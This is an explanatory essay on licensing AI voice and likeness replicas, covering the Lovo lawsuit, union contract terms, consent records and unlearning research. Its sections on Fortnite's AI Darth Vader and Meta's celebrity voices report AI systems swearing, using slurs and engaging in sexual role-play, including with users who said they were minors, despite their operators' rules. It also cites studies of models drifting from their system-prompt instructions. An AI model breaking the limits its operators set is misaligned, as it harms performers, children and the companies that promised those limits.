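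In July 2023 the two actors heard a podcast narrated in what sounded like Lehrman's voice. Its makers had generated the narration with a paid Lovo subscription. Lovo was offering replicas of Lehrman's voice as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman," and it told paying subscribers that they had full commercial rights to whatever they generated, including for advertising. It had also played one of Sage's original recordings next to the replica in a pitch to investors, then posted the presentation on YouTube. After the actors' lawyers complained, Lovo replied that its use was "fully permissioned" and that it had removed both voices anyway, though the actors dispute that it removed them.

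Oetken ruled in July 2025 that the actors could pursue their claims for breach of contract and under New York's consumer protection and civil rights laws. The civil rights law forbids using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Sage could also pursue her copyright claim over her original recording. The court dismissed other claims, including those for trademark infringement and fraud. It dismissed the copyright claims over the replicas' output because copyright protects a particular recording and not the voice heard in it. It also dismissed the claim that training on the recordings infringed copyright, but let the actors rewrite that claim.

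The contract claims show that the parties may set a limit on purpose outside the standard terms. Fiverr's standard terms gave buyers of voice-overs "basic rights" to use a recording forever and for any purpose except commercials. Buyers had to pay more to promote a product, and more again for radio, television or internet commercials. Lovo conceded that it hadn't bought either upgrade, so the investor pitch, which promoted its product, fell outside even the standard terms. But training a voice model isn't making a commercial, and Lovo argued that the basic rights allowed it. Oetken found it plausible that the parties' chat messages had overridden those rights by limiting the recordings to academic research and test scripts. A system that checked only Fiverr's terms would have found no contractual objection to building the Kyle Snow voice.

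Lovo then passed the voices on without those limits. The actors had sold their recordings for research and tests, but any subscriber could use the resulting voices in an advertisement. A customer could have followed Lovo's terms exactly and still used Lehrman's voice without his consent. Oetken held that the promise of full commercial rights was plausibly misleading, because subscribers who relied on it could themselves be liable to the actors under New York's civil rights law.

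No court has decided whether Lovo broke its promises. The actors rewrote their training claim, and Lovo's *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) again called it "conclusory" and "speculative." On May 27, 2026, before the court heard that motion, Lovo filed for liquidation. Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) says the filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company. The court paused the case the next day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026). Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224, a small sum for the class that the two actors hope to represent. In mid-June 2026 the case was still on hold, and the Miami Herald's *AI voice cloning firm Lovo Inc. collapses in Chapter 7 bankruptcy* predicted that it would not go forward.

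A developer can make a license's limits on purpose easier to enforce by producing a different file for each purpose. If the snack company asks for an internal test, the generator could lay the spoken word "draft" over the recording every few seconds. It could release a clean version only after the company has named the medium, territory and dates and paid for them. An employee who later found the test file couldn't easily put it on the air. This works when the developer and the licensee are separate companies and the developer wants to keep to the license. It would not have protected Lehrman and Sage, who gave clean recordings to a buyer that was also the developer.

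## Limits on tone and content

A request can satisfy every limit on product, medium and purpose and still produce something the actor would be ashamed of. For example, the snack company is allowed to advertise potato chips on Canadian radio in March, and it could request an ad that makes fun of people on diets. The snack license requires a cheerful tone and prohibits politics, alcohol and sexual content, but an ad could mock dieters and still meet those terms.

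### Tone, content and association

Tone is how a replica delivers its lines, including its pace, warmth and emotion. Content is what the replica says or, in a video, what it does. Association is what the person seems to endorse as a result. A license can limit any one of these and leave the others open. A narrator might let a publisher use their voice for any novel, including one about a murder, but insist on a neutral delivery. A retired doctor might accept any script or delivery as long as no drug company is paying for the recording.

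The line "Game night starts with a crunch" can break all three kinds of limit. The tone is wrong if the replica whispers it like a threat, and the content is wrong if the company adds "and a cold beer." If the company runs the original, cheerful version as the sponsor's message on a political party's podcast, listeners may conclude that the actor supports the party.

A developer has to check each limit at a different point. In a typical talking character, one model writes a reply as text and a second model speaks it in the replica's voice. The developer can therefore block forbidden words before any audio exists. The developer can check tone only once there is audio, because the same sentence can sound sincere or sarcastic. Association often depends on where the recording ends up, and neither model has access to that information.

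Contracts also tend to protect tone less than content. Under the 2025 Interactive Media Agreement, SAG-AFTRA's contract for video games, producers need no consent for traditional edits to timing, speed, pitch and tone, according to Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025). This exemption is meant for routine sound editing, but an editor can also make a friendly line sound menacing by slowing it and lowering its pitch. A producer could argue that the exemption covers the result. A performer who cares about tone would do better to limit how the finished line may sound, whatever tool produces it.

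### What performers must know in advance

SAG-AFTRA's 2024 agreement with Replica Studios, the AI voice company, entitles performers to know before they consent whether the content will include profanity, sexual situations, religion, political endorsement, or anything else a reasonable person would find controversial. These are disclosures, so a performer who doesn't mind swearing can agree to it. Once the performer has answered, a developer can turn each answer into a rule for the generator. A classifier, software that sorts text or audio into categories, can apply a rule about profanity with little more than a word list, but it can do very little to enforce a rule about anything else a reasonable person would find controversial.

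| Disclosed item | What a classifier can judge from the line alone | What depends on context |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | Nearly all of it | New slang, and words that are rude in only one country |
| Sexual situations | Explicit descriptions | Innuendo, and replies that are innocent until one reads the question |
| Religion | Prayers, scripture and named faiths | Whether "heaven in a bag" counts |
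| Political endorsement | Open support for a well-known candidate | Who is running this month, and which slogans or causes have become partisan |
| Anything controversial to a reasonable person | Very little | The audience, the country and the week's news |

The final item protects performers against subjects that nobody thought to list, so software can't apply it reliably. The same joke about power cuts is harmless in April and in poor taste the week after a hurricane. A language model with access to the news could predict that people would object, but that prediction is a weak basis for refusing the script automatically. It would be better to send the script to the performer, who can decide whether to take the risk.

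The Interactive Media Agreement requires employers to say whether a replica's lines will include profanity, sexual or violent content, or slurs. They must also state the game's genre, the size of the role, and whether the performer is returning to an earlier character, according to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025). These items don't include religion or politics, so a performer who objects to electioneering would need to raise it during negotiations or rely on the general description of the use.

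When an employer hires a performer to work in person, the same information about content is optional. SAG-AFTRA explained during the negotiations that the information is mandatory for replicas because the performer won't be there when the lines are made.

### Scripts and open-ended dialogue

The Replica Studios agreement covers only linear scripted content, in which someone writes the words in advance and the audience hears them in a fixed order. This makes limits on content easy to enforce. The performer can strike lines from the script, and the generator can reject any text that doesn't match the approved version, so only the delivery still needs checking.

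The Interactive Media Agreement also allows real-time generation, in which a replica produces spoken dialogue while someone plays the released game. Games have assembled sentences from recorded phrases for decades. SAG-AFTRA compares this to making a quilt from existing pieces, whereas in real-time generation the software makes the pieces too. The employers had preferred "procedural generation," an older and broader term that would not have clearly distinguished the two practices. In the final offer that SAG-AFTRA published as *Last, Best, and Final A.I. Proposal* (2025), the employers adopted the union's term and excluded from it lines that a replica generates during production. A studio could therefore generate ten thousand replies before release, have people read them, and ship the approved ones as a fixed library. The character would be less responsive to players, but the performer could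 know everything it might say.

According to Slator, an employer must disclose real-time generation and loses the performer's consent if the use stops matching the description the performer agreed to. The consent rule is easy to apply when a studio turns a friendly shopkeeper into a torturer, but harder to apply when a chatbot stays in character all year and then produces one slur.

The agreement's pay rates reflect the difference in volume. For lines generated in advance, the performer earns a session fee for every 300 lines. For real-time generation, GamesBeat reports a minimum of 7.5 times the basic rate. That equals the pay for 2,250 lines generated in advance. The union pointed out that a character that generates lines in real time might say a hundred lines or a million. At ten words a line and 150 words a minute, a million lines would take about 1,100 hours to hear, so nobody will approve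 them one at a time.

The performer can set limits through the license, which can list subjects the character must avoid, specify who may talk to it and for how long, and define what it should do when a conversation approaches a limit. Even a character that stays within these limits in 99.99% of replies will break them about a hundred times in a million replies, and players are likely to record and share the worst examples.

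### Darth Vader in Fortnite

On May 16, 2025, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to Fortnite, its online shooting game. Players who defeated him could recruit him to their team and ask him about topics ranging from battle strategy to the Force, according to Epic Games' *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025). The voice was a replica of that of James Earl Jones, who voiced Vader in the Star Wars films. Jones had reportedly signed over the AI rights to his voice before he died in 2024. His family supported the project and said in a statement published by The Walt Disney Company, which owns Star Wars, that he had always wanted "fans of all ages" to keep experiencing the character.

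Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, wrote Vader's replies. Epic gave it instructions and added filters to block anything that broke Fortnite's rules or might harm players. Someone who examined the game's code found prohibitions on romantic and sexual language, politics, negative talk about bodies, and several other subjects, according to Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*. Vader left the team if a player kept trying to make him break the rules, and the player couldn't recruit him again that session. Children under 13 needed a parent's permission to talk to him, and any player could report what he said.

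Fortnite's update adding an AI-powered Darth Vader went live at 7 a.m. Eastern time. By 8:30, people were sharing a clip in which Vader swore, according to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025). A streamer had cursed while asking him what he liked to eat, and the replica repeated the word to scold her for it, saying "such vulgarity does not become you." Epic said it fixed the problem within 30 minutes and that it shouldn't happen again, according to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*. Kotaku reported that players then found other ways to make the character use offensive language, including slurs. Epic responded to one such clip with another fix.

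In the swearing clip, the stern tone suited Vader, but the content was wrong. The model may have treated quoting a swear word as different from swearing. That distinction is reasonable in most conversations, but not for a family that doesn't want to hear Jones's voice say the word at all. A filter that checked the finished reply against a word list, regardless of context, would have caught it.

Word lists would have missed some of the other replies. When a player asked whether he spoke Spanish, Vader called it a useful language for smugglers. The reply contains no profanity or politics and suits the character, but Spanish speakers could fairly take it as an insult. In another clip, Vader stood near an officially licensed Jeep and told a player that the Force was a better ally than any Jeep Wrangler. This was an unusual failure of association, because Vader was disparaging a brand that had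 a deal with the game. Jeep might object even if Jones's family found it funny. The performer's estate, the character's owner and the game's commercial partners can all set limits on a talking character, and a reply has to satisfy all of them.

Three days after the launch, SAG-AFTRA filed a labor charge, unrelated to the swearing, against Llama Productions, the Epic subsidiary that had signed the union's contract. In its statement, the union accepted that members and their estates may license replicas, but said the company had given no notice and hadn't bargained over replacing the actors who used to imitate Vader's "iconic rhythm and tone" in games. The law firm Proskauer also describes the dispute as being about process, not the technology.

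Epic developed the feature further and in April 2026 introduced Conversations, which lets people who build their own Fortnite games add AI characters to them, according to Carcasole's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*. With Vader, one company wrote the instructions and could correct them within the hour. A platform that offered a licensed voice to thousands of outside creators would need to store the performer's limits where those creators couldn't edit them, and it would need a way to find failures. Disney said that Epic doesn't store recordings or transcripts of conversations with Vader. That is good for children's privacy, but it means an estate has to rely on player reports and clips people post.

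### Meta's celebrity voices

In September 2024, Meta gave its AI assistant the licensed voices of several actors, including John Cena, Kristen Bell and Judi Dench. On April 26, 2025, Jeff Horwitz reported in the Wall Street Journal that Meta had assured the actors it would keep their voices out of sexually explicit conversations. But in the newspaper's tests over several months, the assistant engaged in sexual role-play in the actors' voices, including with users who said they were minors.

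Some of the conversations also involved a Disney character whom Bell had played. Disney said it had never authorized this and demanded that Meta stop. Meta called the newspaper's tests manufactured and said that sexual content made up 0.02% of its assistants' responses to users under 18 over a 30-day period. It nevertheless blocked accounts registered to minors from sexual role-play with its main assistant and restricted explicit audio in the celebrity voices.

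The Vader and Meta failures probably had different causes. Epic's rules prohibited the language that players got Vader to use, but the system didn't follow those rules. Meta, according to the Journal, had made an exception to its ban on explicit content for romantic role-play. An assistant could therefore follow Meta's general policy and still break the company's promise to the actors.

The limits in a likeness license need to be attached to the voice. When a user selects an actor's voice, the system should load that actor's restrictions on top of its ordinary rules and apply whichever is stricter. If an adult then steers the conversation toward something the actor has excluded but the company allows, the assistant could continue in a stock voice. Changing the voice would protect the actor but not a child in the same conversation, to whom the developer has a separate duty whichever voice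 the assistant uses.

### How well models keep to their limits over time

Developers usually give a model its character and restrictions in a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the conversation begins. The model's behavior can drift from these instructions as the conversation gets longer. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu, Bashkansky and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having pairs of chatbots talk to each other, and found significant drift within eight rounds. The paper's analysis suggests that this happens partly because the model gives less weight to the original instructions as the conversation grows.

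The models in that experiment, GPT-3.5 and a version of Llama 2, are now very old, but newer models have had the same problem. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models in conversations of more than 100 rounds. As the conversations went on, the models kept to their assigned personas less closely, especially when they also had a task to complete, and their answers became more like those the same models gave with no persona.

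For a licensed voice, this kind of drift could be fairly harmless. A Vader who turns into a polite assistant may disappoint users, but is unlikely to embarrass the actor's family. Emotional conversations may be riskier. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher, Michala and colleagues found that models tended to move away from their usual helpful character when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. People may well have conversations like these with a familiar and sympathetic voice.

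None of these experiments tested a performer's license, so they don't show how often a current replica would break one. They do suggest that a developer could repeat the license's limits at every turn, or end a session after a set number of exchanges. It could also have a second model check each reply without seeing the rest of the conversation. The second model won't drift, because it checks each reply separately, but it will miss a reply that is offensive only as an answer to a particular question. Checking both the single reply and the recent conversation takes more computation but catches more violations. Drift also can't explain every violation, since Vader was swearing within 90 minutes of his release, after a player simply swore at him.

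### Villains, satire and bad news

A villain has to threaten people, so a license that forbade all threatening language would make Darth Vader unusable. The limit should depend on the target. Vader can promise to crush the rebels, or tell a player that their aim is a disgrace, without insulting anyone's language, religion or body. A classifier that scores replies for hostility will have trouble distinguishing these lines from such insults, since both are hostile. A better classifier would identify whom the line is about and whether that person or group exists outside the game. The limit should also depend on the role, because a performer who agrees to play a murderer has accepted violent lines in that role but hasn't agreed to deliver them as the voice of a navigation app.

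Satire causes the opposite problem, because its literal meaning can be the reverse of its point. Suppose a comedy program wants the snack actor's replica to announce enthusiastically that a certain senator has never been wrong about anything. A classifier might label this a political endorsement, while most listeners would hear an attack. The snack license excludes all political content, so it would bar the line under either reading. If a license excluded only endorsements, someone would have to recognize the satire to apply it correctly.

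Whether satire needs consent can also depend on which recordings the developer used to build the replica. According to Davis+Gilbert, the Interactive Media Agreement has the same First Amendment exception for independently created replicas as the film contract. The exception would cover satire that uses a replica built from podcast interviews, but not one built mainly from the performer's work under the agreement. The same joke in the same voice may therefore need permission in one game but not in another, though players couldn't tell the difference. Even where the exception applies, licensees are still bound by their own promises. A company that has agreed to keep an actor's voice out of politics has probably given up the freedom to use it in political satire, which someone outside the contract would still have.

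Suppose the snack company then finds peanuts in a batch of chips whose label doesn't list them, and wants the replica to read the recall notice on the radio. A recall notice isn't really an advertisement, so the generator should question the request. But if the license covered all of the company's announcements and called for a cheerful tone, a generator that checked each term separately would approve the script, since it mentions no politics, alcohol or sex. The replica would then read a warning about a potentially fatal allergic reaction in a cheerful voice, making the actor sound callous.

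The actor presumably asked for a cheerful tone to seem likable and never considered a recall. A solemn reading of the recall warning would serve that purpose better, but the license doesn't allow one, and the generator shouldn't rewrite the license by itself. It should hold the script and ask the actor, who could approve a serious reading the same afternoon. If the warning can't wait, the company can have an employee read it.

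A live conversation doesn't allow time to consult the actor. If a customer tells the company's cheerful chatbot that their father has just died, it has about a second to respond. The actor and the company therefore need to agree on a fallback in advance. They might let the chatbot use a neutral tone for a few sentences the actor has already approved, then hand the customer over to a person or continue in text.

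## Duration, withdrawal and deletion

The snack license runs for twelve months from January 1, 2026. Suppose the company requests and generates another potato-chip advertisement on December 31, while the license is still in force. It wants to run the advertisement through January and keep the replica in case the actor agrees to another year. The developer has also used the actor's recordings to help train its base speech model and wants to keep selling that model. The license doesn't specify which of these activities must stop when it expires.

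Four rights can end at different times: the rights to generate new performances, show finished work, keep the replica, and keep a base model trained on the recordings. An actor who has just signed with a rival snack brand will mostly want the old advertisements off the air. An actor who worries that the replica could be stolen will want it destroyed, but may be happy for the advertisements to run.

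### Periods in the union contracts

SAG-AFTRA's 2024 agreement with Replica Studios sets a different period for each activity. According to *Replica Studios AMA* (2024), a presentation by the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), a performer can consent to the development of a replica for one year and to the use of their voice in a base model for three years. A game studio can use the replica in pre-production for two years, with an option to renew for one more. The base model probably gets the longest period because it costs the most to train. Ethovox's revenue share, by contrast, lasts as long as its base model does.

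The Commercials Contract's maximum period of use rose from 21 months to 24 in 2025. The period begins ten business days after on-camera shooting starts and is the same for every performer in the commercial (SAG-AFTRA, 2026). After it ends, an old post can stay on the advertiser's social media page without further payment if it isn't relevant to a current campaign, nobody pays to promote it, and the producer takes it down on request.

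If a producer wants to keep using a commercial but can't find the performer, and the union can't find them within 30 days, the producer may renew at the previous rate. This rule treats silence as agreement, but only for existing commercials. When a producer wants a replica to give a new performance and can't find the performer, the union helps search, but the producer still needs consent.

The producer may keep the replica until the period of use ends for the last commercial that used it. If the producer never makes a commercial with it, the producer may keep it for up to 24 months after the performer consents to its creation. The producer needs written consent to keep it longer, for at most 24 months at a time. Without that consent, the producer must permanently delete every copy and certify to the performer within 90 days that it has done so. It doesn't have to destroy finished commercials.

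A producer owes nothing for keeping a replica it isn't using, according to the Joint Policy Committee's *Joint Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) Regarding the 2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts* (2025). The performer can work for competitors in the meantime. But a performer who agrees to let the producer keep the replica for two more years risks its theft or misuse during that time, in return for the chance of another job.

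Film and television producers have more freedom to keep replicas. The 2023 contract had no terms on storage, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Bulletin A.I. Digital Replicas*. The 2026 agreement requires producers to limit replica access to people with a legitimate business need and to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorized copying. Those duties make theft less likely, but they don't limit how long a studio can keep an actor's replica.

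### An advertisement made in the last month

Suppose a producer films an actor for a yogurt commercial on August 19, 2025. The period of use starts ten business days later, on September 3 (allowing for Labor Day), and runs to September 2, 2027. These dates come from the Joint Policy Committee's example. The actor has also agreed that a replica may appear in future commercials for the same yogurt, and the producer starts work on one of those commercials on August 2, 2027.

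The new commercial qualifies because its production began before the original's period ended. It shares that period, but item 68 guarantees it at least six months, so it can run after September 2. SAG-AFTRA's *2025 Commercials Contracts* (2025) describes the rule as the original period or six months, whichever is longer. Neither the clause nor the union's explanation specifies when the six months begin.

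The six months usually begin ten business days after on-camera shooting starts, but a commercial made entirely with a replica may involve no shooting. The six months would end on February 1, 2028 if they begin when production starts, on February 15 if they begin ten business days later, or on March 31 if they begin when the commercial first airs, say on October 1. The contract's general rule for animated commercials offers some support for the last reading, because it starts the period at the first use or 13 weeks after the first voice recording, whichever comes first.

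| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 19, 2025 | The producer films the original commercial |
| September 3, 2025 | The period of use begins |
| August 2, 2027 | Production of the replica commercial begins |
| September 2, 2027 | The original's period ends, and with it the right to start another replica commercial under the same consent |
| February 1, February 15 or March 31, 2028 | The replica commercial's six months end, depending on when they began |
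| 90 days after that | Last day to certify deletion, unless the actor has agreed to an extension |

For at least five months, then, the producer may lawfully hold a working replica that it can't use to start a new commercial without asking again. A developer that stored a single expiry date would delete the replica too early if it used September 2, and would generate commercials that the actor hadn't agreed to if it used the following February or March.

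It's also unclear what counts as starting production. A film shoot has an identifiable first day, but an employee using a generator could type twenty rough prompts on September 2 and claim to have started twenty commercials. The parties could prevent this by requiring an approved script and a booked air date before production counts as started. They could also write the end date into the consent. The union's standard form for replicas has no field for one, so they would have to add it to the description of use.

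The six-month minimum affects other performers too. The period of use applies to the whole commercial, so if the producer hires a live actor to appear beside the replica in August 2027, the right to use that actor's work also expires after about six months. An advertiser that wants a long campaign has a good reason to make its replica commercials early.

### Strikes and death

Under the Commercials Contract, a union strike over that contract suspends performers' consent without ending it. Producers can't rely on any consent to create new replica performances during the strike. Otherwise, they could replace striking performers with replicas, and the strike would put little pressure on advertisers. The suspension doesn't by itself take existing commercials off the air.

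The film and television agreement that took effect in July 2026 has a narrower rule. According to the Association of Talent Agents, a producer can't use a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could have refused to work. A studio could therefore still use a replica to fix a misspoken line, because that never requires consent.

A generator can calculate an expiry date in advance, but not the dates of a strike. The developer therefore has to know which union contract covers each license and be able to pause all the licenses under one contract without affecting the others. The pause should leave the end dates unchanged, because the Commercials Contract suspends consent without adding the lost weeks back. A producer therefore probably loses two months of generation in a two-month strike.

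A performer's consent under the Commercials Contract remains valid after death unless the performer limited it. In the contract's example, the yogurt actor has died. The producer may still make the magic-carpet commercial, which fits the agreed description, but needs permission from the estate or another rights holder to make the mountaintop commercial, which does not. If nobody can identify the rights holder, the union can consent instead. The estate receives the pay for the mountaintop commercial.

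Even the permitted commercial could distress viewers who know that the actor died last week, because they may see a dead woman floating through her house while her children watch. The contract separately requires specific consent for anything that could offend a reasonable person, and the estate could argue that the actor's death has made a harmless description offensive. A producer would be wise to ask the family first. Performers who want the use of their replicas to end when they die have to add that term themselves, because the SAG-AFTRA form has no box for it.

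Under the Replica Studios agreement, the right to consent passes to the performer's estate, which then answers new requests. The Commercials Contract's rule also determines what happens to permissions already granted. A license should cover both new requests and existing permissions.

State law applies even where there is no union contract. California's AB 1836, in force since January 2025, covers replicas of dead performers in films, television programs and sound recordings. Anyone who makes or distributes such a replica without the rights holders' consent is liable for the greater of $10,000 or actual damages. The law exempts uses such as news, satire and documentaries. California's protection lasts 70 years after death. Other states that recognize such rights protect them for 10 to 100 years, according to MultiState's *Digital Replica Legislation in 2026 Expands Right of Publicity* (2026).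 Several states were considering new or longer terms in 2026. A national campaign with a long-dead actor may therefore need permission in some states but not in others.

### Changing one's mind

Performers may also want to withdraw consent before the license expires. Suppose that in May the snack actor learns that the company has been using child labor, or develops diabetes and no longer wants to advertise potato chips. The Commercials Contract's replica terms have rules for expiry, strikes and death, but none that lets a performer withdraw consent because they have changed their mind. By contrast, the union's form lets a producer decide at any time not to use the replica.

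Narrativ's marketplace is an exception. A performer who leaves can have both the replica and the recordings deleted, according to *New agreement gives actors control over AI voice replication*, an unsigned article about the deal. Deletion is relatively easy for a marketplace that sells one advertisement at a time, because no brand has paid for a year of future access.

The case for a general right to withdraw starts from the fact that a replica removes a person's ability to refuse new work. An actor who comes to dislike a product can skip the next recording session, though they may owe damages, but a licensee with a replica can keep generating new endorsements after the actor objects. If consent matters because people should control what others make them appear to say, it seems odd to let a contract signed in January override a clear refusal in May.

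The licensee will reply that it relied on the signature. It may have bought airtime, hired other actors and built a campaign around the voice, and it paid for twelve months partly so that it could plan. The actor could also use a right to withdraw at any moment as a threat. If the snack company has booked its largest campaign for the week of a championship game, the actor could demand double the fee on the Monday before. Companies would then pay less for every license, including those of performers who would never make such a demand.

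These losses mostly concern finished work, since the company has usually spent much less on advertisements that nobody has written yet. A sensible default would let the actor stop new generation after, say, 30 days' notice, while finished advertisements run to the end of their agreed period. The actor would refund the unused part of the generation fee. If the company had paid $6,000 for a year of generation and another $6,000 for the right to show the results, an actor who stopped generation halfway through the year would return $3,000. The parties could also agree that, for a serious cause such as a criminal charge against the company, the actor can withdraw faster and have finished advertisements taken down too.

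This compromise doesn't work for a video game that generates its villain's lines as people play. There is no finished performance to leave running, so stopping generation silences the villain for everyone who bought the game. The studio could agree in advance to keep a replacement voice ready and ask for a longer notice period in which to switch. A performer who wants to be able to leave should negotiate this before release, when the replacement is still cheap.

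European data protection law already lets people withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time, though a developer whose legal basis is a contract rather than consent may be able to continue using the data.

### What a developer can delete

Deletion is fairly simple when the replica is a separate file. Many developers leave the base model unchanged and store what is specific to one person in a small set of additional weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The developer can erase those weights, the recordings and any numerical summary of the voice. Backups and copies held by licensees are harder to track down. One solution is to encrypt each replica with its own key and keep the key on the developer's server. When the license ends, the developer destroys the key, which makes every encrypted copy unusable, including any the developer has forgotten about, but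 doesn't affect copies that someone has saved unencrypted.

A base model trained on thousands of voices does not store any of them separately, because each recording slightly adjusted many of the same weights. Retraining from scratch without an actor's recordings is the most reliable way to remove their influence, but it is expensive to do for one person. A cheaper approach is to leave the recordings out of the next version and retire the old one on a fixed date. A three-year limit on the use of a voice in a base model would fit this schedule well, since few developers sell the same model for longer than that.

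Retraining still doesn't stop the model from imitating the actor. Many speech models can now use a sample of about three seconds to copy a voice that wasn't in their training data. A clip from a radio advertisement is enough, and the Commercials Contract lets producers keep finished advertisements. Even after a developer had truthfully certified that it had deleted the replica, the recordings and the old base model, a customer could rebuild the voice the same day.

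### Making a speech model forget

Researchers have tried to remove a model's ability to imitate one person while leaving the rest of the model intact. This is a form of machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer has some particular knowledge or skill. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the first attempt to do this for voices copied from short samples, using a speech model called VoiceBox.

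Their method uses two copies of the model. When the original is given a text without a voice sample, it reads the text in a voice that varies at random. The researchers train the second copy to produce that random voice whenever it receives a sample from the person to be forgotten. They also continue its normal training on other speakers so that it can still imitate them. Errors on the forgotten voices count for 80% of the training objective and errors on the others for 20%. The replacement voice has to vary because a user could reverse a fixed change, for example by lowering the actor's pitch if the model always raised it by the same amount.

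Kim and colleagues measured how close the model's choice of voice came to random when it received a sample from a speaker it had been made to forget. Their method scored highest of those they compared, 2.95% above the original model, and the quality for other speakers stayed high. That percentage measures randomness on the researchers' own scale, not the chance that a listener would still recognize the actor, which is what the actor would want to know.

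In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to another speech model, StyleTTS2, and tried to suppress 1, 15 and 100 voices. They retrained only the part of the model that determines speaker identity. Half the time, they gave it a sample of a voice to be forgotten but trained it to produce a voice it was allowed to keep. In some versions, they also penalized output close to a voice to be forgotten.

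The researchers effectively suppressed up to 15 voices. When there were many voices to suppress, however, an output could avoid sounding like the person in the sample but still closely resemble someone else whose voice was meant to be suppressed. Voices from the training data were also harder to suppress than unfamiliar ones, so the voices of performers who sold recordings for a base model are harder to remove than those of people who never dealt with the developer.

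Lertpetchpun and colleagues also tested a simple filter, which compares each incoming sample with recordings of the people on the list and substitutes another voice if the sample is too similar to them. The table gives results for a list of 15 speakers who were not in the model's training data. The maximum similarity is 1, and a separation score of 0.5 means the results for kept and forgotten voices can't be told apart.

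| Measure | Original model | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the sample, voices to keep | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Similarity to the sample, voices to forget | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Separation between the two groups | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Naturalness for kept voices, out of 5 | 4.30 | 4.29 |

The filter damaged the voices it was supposed to leave alone almost as much as those it was supposed to block. The speech still sounded natural, but often in the wrong person's voice. This was probably because the filter treated a sample as a match if it was similar enough to any recording on the list. The list had recordings of 15 people, and many speakers who weren't on it resembled at least one of them. A licensing business using this filter would refuse paying customers who had permission to use an actor's voice.

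The similarity scores can't settle whether a voice has been removed, because they are so close for the right person and the wrong one. The original model's outputs scored 0.90 against the speaker they were imitating and 0.91, on a slightly different comparison, against the most similar other person on the list. Tests with listeners who know the actor would be more convincing.

The design also creates a consent problem. Lertpetchpun and colleagues trained the model to respond to a sample of a forgotten person's voice with another real speaker's voice. That is fine for an experiment, but a commercial developer that did the same could put one actor's voice in an advertisement because a different actor had withdrawn. The developer would need replacement voices that belong to nobody, or to people who had agreed to be substitutes.

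A quicker method, described in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (2026), leaves the model's weights unchanged. It calculates in advance which direction in the model's internal activity corresponds to the opted-out speaker. While the model generates speech, the method subtracts the activity in that direction and keeps the rest, which carries the words and rhythm. Because it needs no retraining and a developer can switch it off again, it would suit a strike or a dispute better than permanent unlearning. However, it works only on a server that the developer controls. Lertpetchpun and colleagues point out that, with such methods, anyone who has the weights can run the model without the extra step.

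All of these methods require recordings of the person to be forgotten, so a developer that has promised both to delete an actor's recordings and to make its model forget the voice has to do the forgetting first. To block future attempts to copy the voice, it also has to keep some description of the voice to compare with new samples. The actor would have to agree to that, and might reasonably prefer a stored voiceprint, used only to refuse such attempts, to a complete deletion that would let anyone try to copy the voice again.

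### Forgetting a face

Image researchers face the same trade-off between removing one person and preserving others. An early approach retrained a face generator to produce an average face in place of the forgotten person's. This becomes less reliable when many people ask to be forgotten, because pushing them all toward one face can also distort faces that should stay the same. *SUGAR* (2025) gives each forgotten person a separate substitute face and explicitly trains the model to preserve everyone else's.

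A model that can no longer reproduce one photograph of a person may still be able to reproduce their likeness from other images. *LEGATO* (2026) uses a single image to retrain a generator of three-dimensional faces so that it can no longer reconstruct that person, then tests it on other images of them. An actor needs removal to work across images at least this well, since the public may have thousands of pictures of them at different ages and in different makeup.

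*IREU* (2026) presents the method closest to commercial replicas, for systems that make new portraits of a person from a supplied photograph. In these systems, an encoder turns the photograph into a list of numerical features, from which the system generates a portrait. The researchers compare pairs of images in which only the face has been swapped, and treat the features that change most as those that carry identity. They then retrain the encoder to scramble those features for people on the forget list and leave everyone else's unchanged. A simpler baseline disturbs all of a forgotten person's features together. Since only the encoder changes, a customer who still has the old one could presumably put it back, so the developer would need to keep the system on its own servers.

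## Consent records that machines can read

A consent record is a machine-readable statement of who permits what, for whom, and until when. A developer must know that a performer has objected before it can block their face or voice, but it needs much more detailed information to enforce the limits in a likeness license, and most of that is in a signed PDF. A language model could read the PDF before each request, but it might interpret a term such as "potato-chip advertisements" differently each time, and neither the performer nor the licensee would have approved any of those interpretations. With a consent record, the two sides can agree on the interpretation once, when they sign.

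### What a record has to contain

Companies already keep similar records for privacy purposes. Kantara Initiative's *Consent Receipt Specification* describes a record of a person's permission to process their data, in a form that both people and software can read. ISO/IEC's *Privacy technologies — Consent record information structure* (2023) is an international specification for the same kind of record. A likeness record also has to cover what a company may make the person appear to say.

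For the snack license, the record would identify the actor, the company and the replica, and give separate end dates for generating speech, publishing it and keeping the replica. It would need a status that someone can switch to "suspended" during a strike, and a contact for questions the license doesn't answer. It should also include a cryptographic fingerprint of the signed contract, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the document. A developer can use it to check that the record and the contract belong together.

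The parties can keep the record in a public registry, in a license file on a web server, or in metadata, which is information stored inside a media file. A registry is easy to update, but a developer has to know whom to look up, which is difficult if a customer uploads an unlabeled voice clip. A license file can hold longer terms, but the developer needs its address. Metadata travels with a recording, so an editor who receives the file can read the terms without looking them up. However, a replica is usually a set of model weights, which don't retain the metadata from the actor's original recordings, so the developer has to attach the record to the replica itself.

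### The Human Consent Standard

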